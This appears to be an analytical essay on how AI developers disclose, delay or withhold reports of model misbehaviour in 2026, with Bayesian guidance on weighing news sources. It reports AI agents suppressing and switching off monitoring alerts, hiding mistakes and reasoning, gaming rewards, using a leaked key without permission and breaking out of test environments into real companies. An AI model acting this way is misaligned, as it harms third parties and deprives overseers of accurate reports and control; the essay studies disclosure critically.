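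With the right monitoring, developers can detect incidents very quickly. California's complaint says that OpenAI noticed within minutes when an agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. However, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported a few weeks later that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That finding isn't in the table because it has no date of its own, but it bears on every row, because a developer could honestly report everything its monitors recorded and still leave out a lot.

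### How long it took to tell people

The police in Philadelphia called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable. Hoefer points out that the episode involves at least three separate dates: when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when it told the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives all three. Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and was unaware of it for 72 of those days, about nine-tenths of the delay.

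Nine days is still slow for passing on one false tip about a murder, since a phone call would have been enough. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent those nine days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had been practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic says that this incident and others it found had "minimal real-world impact". That is accurate, but Anthropic deserves little credit in this case, because the police department's spam filter stopped the tip.

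For the three July break-ins, Anthropic began looking after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and had contacted the organisations it could reach by 30 July, at most nine days later. The little evidence available suggests that Anthropic tells people within about a week and a half of noticing. The table has too few dates to make a similar estimate for OpenAI. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, and other rows lack either the date OpenAI noticed or the date it told anyone.

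The Australian case shows why the missing dates matter. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The Australian government heard about it 84 days after the access. That delay is equally consistent with OpenAI having poor monitoring but reporting the access promptly once it noticed in early September, or noticing in June and waiting nearly three months to tell the government about access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An accusation of concealment therefore depends on when OpenAI noticed the access, a date only OpenAI can supply.

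OpenAI was much slower to disclose the six cases it published on 16 September, in which its models hid mistakes, used a stranger's leaked password-like key without permission, or passed files and messages where they shouldn't have. It had discovered one of them 38 days before publication, another 69 days before and three others 114 days before. OpenAI says its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or include them in a new model's documentation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. This habit is plausible for a research organisation, which is used to publishing papers rather than alerts, but waiting also lets the company choose when bad news comes out.

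### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published with the six cases, is meant to end this habit. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then decide how to handle it. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve outside organisations, go on a slower track with no fixed limit. Employees who want a case disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

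If the longer limit had applied from the day of discovery, disclosure would have come too late in all five cases with known discovery dates. The quickest took 27 business days. The 20 September episode became public sooner, within a week.

The framework's weakness is its slow track, where OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The rules are therefore strictest for incidents that mostly concern OpenAI and loosest for those that harm others. A break-in can justify a longer wait before publication, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for telling the victim while leaving the public report open-ended. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, which would help if it did so regularly.

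The framework also makes a developer's silence somewhat easier to interpret. Before September, OpenAI had made no public promise about when it would report a misbehaving model. Now, proof that staff withheld a case for two months after it was ready to report would show that the company had broken its own rule. But outsiders can't see how staff classify cases, so a developer could meet every deadline by saying that awkward cases need more investigation.

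### When publicity came first

In 18 cases it is reasonably clear whether the developer was the first to disclose the incident. Someone else was first in three of them (17%), all involving OpenAI. If someone else also turns out to have been first in the Australian and Wikimedia cases, the total would be five of 20 (25%).

Of the three cases, the Hugging Face attack looks least like concealment, because OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents were responsible when the victim disclosed the attack. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after third parties had reported it. OpenAI may have known about the intrusion earlier or may have learned of it from those reports.

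The German wiki incident is the most troubling. The wiki had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents filled it with thousands of posts. Researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA.

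OpenAI later said that it had not disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. That is a reasonable answer for a researcher who wants to know what kinds of misbehaviour are possible, but a poor one for the wiki's owner, who would want to know that a company's agents were using it. Whether this was concealment depends mainly on whether OpenAI told the owner and whether it had led anyone to believe that nothing similar had happened beyond the cases it had published. On the public evidence, OpenAI deliberately withheld the information, which is a reason to be less confident that nothing similar has happened when the company reports nothing.

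### Why disclosures come in clusters

Nine days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic announced three break-ins of its own. Twelve days after the report on the German wiki, OpenAI published six more cases. A suspicious reader might think that companies withhold bad news until a rival is already in trouble.

It would be rational for a developer to disclose an incident after a rival has disclosed a similar one. The second disclosure attracts less attention than the first, and it lets both companies describe the problem as industry-wide, as OpenAI's spokesperson did when California sued. Staying silent also becomes riskier, because reporters and officials start asking every other developer whether the same thing has happened there.

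But a company can also learn where to look from a rival's announcement. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its July search. If so, it had records it hadn't read, rather than known cases it was withholding. This extra attention is a bit like the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients. Similar models tested in similar ways can also be expected to fail at around the same time.

When a company noticed an incident helps to separate these explanations. If it noticed only after the rival's announcement, the announcement probably led to the discovery. If it had noticed months earlier, it was holding the case back, for good or bad reasons. OpenAI had discovered all five of its dated cases before the wiki report appeared, so it knew about at least those five and had not yet disclosed them. Anthropic says it found its first three after OpenAI's announcement.

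Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that, and some members of Congress haven't been willing to. In August the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, released a letter with questions for Anthropic (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, the office complained that the company hadn't said whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anything odd in the test environments before 23 July. The office also asked whether anyone kept network logs, and whose job it was to review them. These are good questions because the answers could prove Anthropic's account wrong. One unanswered question in a long letter is only weak evidence that the answer is embarrassing, but the longer Anthropic leaves it unanswered, the less its account of the July search should count in its favour.

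### Why counts don't rank companies

Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year and discloses 80% of them, and another has twenty and discloses 20%. The first publishes eight and the second four. The second had twice as many incidents and hid or missed most of them, but it would look twice as safe in a ranking by published incidents.

Two rates are hidden inside those percentages:

published incidents = actual incidents × detection rate × disclosure rate

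The second developer could have noticed ten of its twenty incidents, disclosed four and withheld six. It could also have noticed only four and disclosed them all. The published count would be four in either case, so it doesn't show whether the developer withheld any incidents.

California's lawsuit provides rare figures for estimating how many of its known incidents a developer disclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. If both figures use the same definition, the company had disclosed at most 34% of the incidents it knew about. The definitions may differ, because the state compiled the first figure and OpenAI supplied the second. The allegations are also untested, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

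Developers may also tell the people affected by an incident without telling the public. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these incidents had never become public. If this is right, it would be too simple to say that OpenAI "hid 50 incidents", because for many of the 50 or so unpublished incidents it told the people with the strongest claim to know. The public may still have had a claim, particularly if OpenAI was reassuring people about its safety at the time, as California alleges.

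No state attorney general has obtained a comparable total from any other developer, so Anthropic or Meta might have disclosed 90% of what they know, or 10%. It would be unfair to conclude from OpenAI's 34% either that it discloses less than other developers or that they disclose just as little.

Companies also differ in what they call an incident. In February Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, partly by writing notes to an imagined reviewer. Anthropic described this in a long post about its training methods. OpenAI published a broadly similar discovery, that a model in training was trying to hide its mistakes, as one of six numbered incidents. Someone who counted incident reports would include OpenAI's case and miss Anthropic's. What counts as one incident is also arbitrary, since twenty visa applications and thousands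 of posts on a wiki each take up one row in the table.

A fairer comparison would divide incidents by the amount of activity. Anthropic says it found four break-ins in about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. On its own, this rate mostly reflects how many transcripts Anthropic has. It would be useful alongside an equivalent rate from OpenAI, with the same definition of a break-in and a similar mix of tests.

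Better monitoring can make a company look worse. After July, Anthropic introduced a system that watches tests as they run, blocks attempts to get out of the test environment and alerts a human. If it works, there should be fewer break-ins but more recorded attempts. If Anthropic publishes those attempts, its incident count will rise while its models become less dangerous to everyone else. A newspaper that ranked developers by published incidents would then penalize Anthropic for improving, and other developers would learn to publish less.

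### The cases that aren't there

The table leaves out successful concealment, and no calculation from its rows can correct for this. Late disclosure seems common across the industry. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Outsiders could estimate how many incidents are missing if they had two independent lists. Biologists count fish this way. They tag and release one catch, then see how many of the next catch have tags. Suppose a developer's private records contain 20 incidents and outside researchers, working separately, have found ten, of which five are also in the developer's records. The researchers found a quarter of the developer's incidents. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there are about 40 in total. The two lists cover 25 of them,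 so about 15 are on neither list.

The estimate assumes that outsiders are no more likely to notice an incident the developer noticed than any other incident. In practice, both will notice the dramatic ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate also requires the developer's private list of incidents, because a published list leaves out any the developer concealed. An auditor with the private list could measure concealment more directly by checking which incidents the company knew about and never reported to anyone.

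Other companies' tests can supply part of a second list. In October, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment, according to The Vanguard USA. A rival has an obvious motive to publish such a claim, but this one is easier to check than most because anyone with access to the model can run the same test. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models involved in many of the incidents in the table.

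OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that would let auditors see somewhat more of its work. According to Inc. Russia, researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will get access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo, which will look for signs that models are hiding misbehaviour, can examine only models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance. OpenAI can also withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

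An auditor who could choose periods at random would learn much more. If it examined 30 randomly chosen weeks and found no concealed incidents, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of all weeks contained one, provided it would have recognised a concealed incident. If OpenAI picked the 30 weeks, the auditor could infer very little about the other weeks from the same result.

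## How far a report should move the estimate

Almost everyone who reads about a hidden incident has to rely on a newspaper story, a post by a former employee or a company statement, rather than an auditor's findings. They have to choose a likelihood ratio for that report, and the hard part is still judging how likely the report would be if the accusation were false.

Suppose a newspaper would hear about and publish 30% of true incidents of some kind. If careful editing means that it would publish a false story of that kind 5% of the time, its report has a ratio of 6. If looser editing raises the 5% to 15%, the ratio falls to 2. From a prior of 10%, the careful newspaper's story takes a reader to 40% and the careless one's to 18%, even if the two stories are word for word the same. (All the priors and ratios in these examples are illustrative.)

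### What a source could see and what it stands to lose

An engineer who read the transcript of a test may misunderstand it, but at least knows it exists. A colleague who heard about it over lunch could be wrong about both what it says and whether it exists. Reporters often describe both people as "familiar with the matter", so readers learn little from the phrase about a source's access to the evidence.

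A source who could lose a job or valuable shares by speaking out has less reason to invent a story. The source may still be mistaken, because people will also take that risk for something they sincerely but wrongly believe. An employee who lost an internal argument about safety may also make the decision sound more reckless than it was without saying anything false.

Specific claims deserve more weight if somebody can check them, because a false claim that names a model, a month and a victim is easy to disprove. On 5 August 2026 The Information cited unnamed sources who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems and altered its internal environment. Meta confirmed a break-in the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. In its statement, Meta said the model had exploited a security flaw in another party's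 service, but didn't mention any alteration. The sources were therefore right about the break-in, but the more damaging claim, that the model had altered the company's environment, still depended on their word.

Newspapers also give a company a chance to stop a false story when they ask for comment before publishing. That chance is less useful if the company could refute the story only by revealing secrets.

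The table gives rough ratios for the claim that a developer's AI agent broke into a real organisation. Nobody has measured these.

| Source | What it can know first-hand | What it gains or risks | Illustrative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim with logs | That somebody broke in, when and how | May want compensation; risks embarrassment | 30 to 100 for the break-in; 5 to 10 for who did it |
| Named employee with documents | What the documents record | May have a grievance; risks dismissal or a lawsuit | 10 to 30 |
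| Named employee relying on memory | What they saw or heard at work | The same | 4 to 10 |
| Unnamed staff in a careful newspaper | Anything from the logs to gossip | Risk less, because the public can't hold them to account | 3 to 10 |
| Rival | Its own tests of a public model | Gains customers | 1.5 to 3; 10 or more if outsiders can repeat the test |
| Foreign government | Intercepted messages and spies' reports | Gains in trade or security | 1.5 to 4 |
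| Official denial | Nearly everything | Avoids lawsuits and bad publicity; risks penalties if caught lying | 0.6 to 1 if vague; 0.1 to 0.3 if specific and costly to fake |

A victim's logs are excellent evidence of a break-in but may not identify the intruder, as happened at Hugging Face.

A foreign government may have better access than any reporter, but it chooses what to release, and readers can't question its source. American analysts had the same problem with Curveball, the Iraqi defector. If the government publishes records that others can examine, its report deserves a much higher ratio than the table gives.

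An official denial has a ratio below 1 if innocent companies are more likely to issue it than guilty ones. If a company would issue a vague denial of 90% of false accusations and 60% of true ones, the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, and a reader whose estimate is 36% should lower it to 27%. Falsely swearing that no model accessed any outside system in May is much riskier for a company than issuing a vague denial. If only 10% of guilty companies would swear to this, compared with 90% of innocent ones, the same reader should go from 36% to 6%.

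### One source counted three times

A report with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the probability that an accusation is true from 10% to 36%. If two more outlets publish the story but rely on the same source, the probability stays at 36%, because repeating the claim doesn't make the source less likely to be lying or mistaken. If the three outlets had independent sources, each with a ratio of 5, the combined ratio would be 125 and the probability 93%.

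A reader who mistakes the first situation for the second therefore ends up almost certain of something that is probably false.

Many sources are only partly independent. With R₁ and R₂ for two reports and C for the claim, their combined ratio is

[P(R₁ | C) / P(R₁ | not C)] × [P(R₂ | R₁, C) / P(R₂ | R₁, not C)]

The second bracket compares how likely the second report is in each case, given that the first has appeared. It equals 1 when the second outlet merely copies the first. If the second outlet finds a different employee who attended the same meeting, the bracket might be 1.5, because the new witness can confirm what people said there but not whether they were right. The probability then rises from 36% to 45%.

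One report can quickly look like several, as happened with the Axios story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* soon followed. All three attribute the allegations to Axios, so a reader who has seen the original should give each a ratio of about 1. Business Today's headline also makes the story sound more one-sided by quoting a demand to stop training that only some of the insiders supported.

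IBTimes UK adds one comment that might count as separate evidence. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies had begun to shift in June. But he may know some of the people who spoke to Axios, and a change in attitudes is weaker evidence than a test result.

### What to believe the day before Google's confirmation

On Friday 18 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a hacking test in May. Google confirmed it the same day, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Readers already had good reason to wonder about Google on Thursday, before any story was published.

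By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each admitted that a model had broken into a real organisation during a test at Irregular. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes the firm as saying that the three cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Asked whether any other clients were affected, a spokesperson said only that an investigation was continuing. A testing company has to protect its clients' secrets whether or not there were more cases, so this refusal should get a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

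A reader who knew that Google was also a client could reasonably have started with a rough prior of 50% that something had gone wrong in its tests too. Something had gone wrong for all three of the clients whose tests were public, but that was why the public had learned about them. Clients whose tests went well had nothing to announce, so three out of three probably overstates the rate among all clients.

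Google's silence should then have lowered the estimate. If Google had a 60% chance of announcing a break-in by mid-September, it had a 40% chance of staying silent about one. Multiplying even odds by 0.4 gives odds of 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29%. On Thursday, this reader might therefore have put the probability of a Gemini break-in at about 30%, while somebody who had missed the news about Irregular might have put it at 5%.

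If the newspaper had published its story without Google's confirmation, the right posterior would have depended on how good the sourcing was. A likelihood ratio of 3 would suit one person's vague, second-hand account, while 20 would suit accounts from several people with direct knowledge who gave the month, the testing firm and the method.

| Illustrative prior | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
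| 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 30% | 56% | 90% |

In this grid, the prior matters slightly more than the quality of the report. Raising the prior from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 8, while raising the report's likelihood ratio from 3 to 20 multiplies them by 6.7. A reader who knew about Irregular and saw a weak story should therefore have been a little more confident than one who didn't know and saw a strong story. With a narrower range of priors, the quality of the report would have mattered more.

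Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so a list of the developers it notified would have moved the probability close to 0 or 100%. An official with the power to demand that list wouldn't have needed Google's records.

Google's confirmation was much stronger evidence than any entry in the table of sources, because companies hardly ever admit to break-ins that didn't happen. Irregular also confirmed the incident, according to *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* in The Business Times. Coverage that included these confirmations added evidence to the original story, unlike articles that only repeated the Axios report.

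### Four break-ins with one cause

Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a string of seemingly separate breakouts was largely one problem, the open internet connection at a single supplier, Irregular.

The four announcements are therefore much weaker evidence about how often AI developers lose control of their models than four unrelated failures would be. But they are strong evidence about any fifth company that ran the same tests, so the news about Irregular should have raised a reader's prior for Google.

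Constantin's argument goes a little too far if it suggests the models' behaviour is unimportant. An open connection explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it guessed passwords until it got into a real company's service, as Gemini did. The models also behaved differently once inside real systems. Google says Gemini stopped each time it recognised that a system was real, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 suspected it was inside a real company and carried on, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026).

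### Did Google conceal the break-ins?

Google knew about the break-ins from late July but didn't disclose them publicly until about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal asked. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google says it had told the three companies and federal authorities. Google said the incident didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped.

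Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to test their systems, and nobody suggests that these three had invited Gemini. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that models were going beyond what they should do and carrying out real cyberattacks. The public may also need to know about an incident that did no damage, since a near-miss can be a useful warning.

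Google had a poor reason for staying silent, but on the confirmed facts its silence was deliberate non-disclosure to the public, not concealment. Concealment would also require that Google misled somebody or withheld the fact from somebody with a right to it. The victims had the strongest claim to know, and Google says it informed them. California's law probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and there is no public sign that Gemini deceived Google to get around its controls.

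Google's delay in disclosing the break-ins would become concealment if it had misled someone in the meantime. In early August, the White House invited Google and other developers to discuss a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Google had heard from Irregular only days before. The public doesn't know when Google told federal authorities about the break-ins or what it told them. If it informed them by early August, the complaint is mainly that everyone else had to wait. If it assured officials that month that its tests had gone safely, and corrected this only after a reporter called, the accusation of concealment would be much stronger. A dated copy of Google's notice to the authorities would help show which happened.

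The reassuring details also need checking. Google didn't name the version of Gemini or the companies, so outsiders can't ask the companies whether they were harmed. The test transcripts should show whether the model stopped when it recognised its mistake.

Whether or not Google acted wrongly, its silence is now weaker evidence that nothing has happened. Google doesn't think a harmless break-in requires an announcement, so the 60% chance of disclosure in the example was probably too high. The Google and Meta cases also show that OpenAI isn't the only developer whose incidents can reach the public through someone else first.

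### The Q* reports

The reports about OpenAI's Q* mixed claims that deserved different amounts of trust. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Five days later, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity.

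Reuters linked the warning to Q*, a project that some people at OpenAI reportedly thought could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Q* could reportedly solve certain maths problems at the level of a schoolchild. The sources described the letter as one of several reasons for Altman's dismissal. Reuters hadn't seen the letter and said it couldn't verify what Q* could do.

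The Verge then quoted another unnamed person, who said that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* later that month, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and wouldn't discuss it. His answer was good evidence that the project was real, since people don't usually call a made-up story a leak, but it didn't show whether the project was dangerous.

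Readers could also have checked how surprising the reported ability was. OpenAI had said in March 2023 that GPT-4, which it already sold, scored 92% on a standard set of primary-school maths problems, so solving such problems was not a breakthrough in itself. If Q* mattered, it was because of how it learned to solve them or how well the method would work on harder ones.

The part about the method held up best. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly called Q*. That September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and press reports identified it as the product of Strawberry. OpenAI said its new reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The leakers seem to have been right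 that something important was happening.

The claim about Altman's dismissal held up less well. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and did not release the full review. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, also described the problem as one of honesty. She said in 2024 that he had withheld information from the board, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

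No copy of the letter appears to have become public, so it is still uncertain whether the letter existed. A sensible reader in 2023 might have given the Reuters report a likelihood ratio of 10 for the existence of Q* and only 3 for the claim that it contributed to Altman's dismissal. A ratio of 3 would raise a 10% prior for the dismissal claim to 25%. If The Verge's conflicting source had a ratio of 0.4, the probability would then fall to 12%.

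Even if every detail had been true, the report wouldn't have shown that OpenAI concealed Q* from someone with a right to know. The company had no general duty to announce a research project. The directors had a much stronger claim to know about it than the public, and according to Reuters, researchers were warning them.

### More than two dozen sources on unreleased models

The sources in the Axios report of 24 November 2026 claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI had better models than they sold. More seriously, they told Mills that the models had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Developers have often monitored a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version that would satisfy the people checking it.

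Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Mills writes that the models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

The sources did not say that either company had lied to a regulator or hidden a particular test result from somebody entitled to see it, so their account is weak evidence of concealment, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. A company whose models are hard to control has more to hide, but it may not be hiding anything.

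The report is strong evidence that people in and around the companies are arguing about whether to release or even train such models. Many of the sources may be part of that argument, so they could know about it without seeing secret results. The report is weaker evidence about how many employees are worried. Two dozen people would be about 0.2% of staff if the two companies employed 10,000 between them, and worried employees are more likely to contact a reporter than contented ones.

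The number of sources could easily mislead readers about the claim that the models are hard to control. If 24 people had independent evidence and each person's report had a ratio of just 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5^24, or about 17,000. That would raise a prior of 10% to more than 99.9%. But if all 24 were repeating what two colleagues had told them, the combined ratio would be 1.5^2, or 2.25, and the posterior would be 20%. Readers can't tell how many of the sources ran the tests themselves. The right ratio is probably well away from both extremes, since the sources come from more than one company but colleagues share information.

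A prior of 10% is also too low for this claim, because the companies had already published awkward evidence about their own models. OpenAI had reported that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and Anthropic had reported that a model had tried to leave its test environment. A reader of these reports might already have been 60% sure that at least one of the two companies had an internal model it couldn't reliably control in tests. A ratio of 3 would take that reader to 82%. So the Axios story can be very alarming and probably right, but still not greatly change the estimate of someone who had followed the subject.

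Neither company's reply, as Mills quotes it, denies that its internal models are hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that a model isn't safe merely because nobody outside can use it, and that the company might choose delay or restraint despite the cost. It also said it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, to improve security.

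The lack of a denial slightly favours the sources, since a company with well-controlled models would want to say so. But companies often avoid discussing unreleased models, and Anthropic had recently listed its shares, which gave its lawyers another reason for caution. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 is enough for the missing denial. Anthropic's claim about the delay is more useful because anyone with access to its training records could check the dates.

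The most informative documents would be each company's test results, showing how often the model bypassed a control or gave a false account of its reasoning, and in how many attempts. California officials could compare these results with the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send to the state. A mismatch would be evidence that a company had misled its regulator, which the Axios sources did not allege.

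Testimony from the sources could help too. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman, responded to the story by saying Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. If they testified under oath, they would risk prosecution for lying, which should raise the ratio assigned to their claims. Members of Congress could also ask each of them which tests they had run or seen, to find out how many separate accounts there were.
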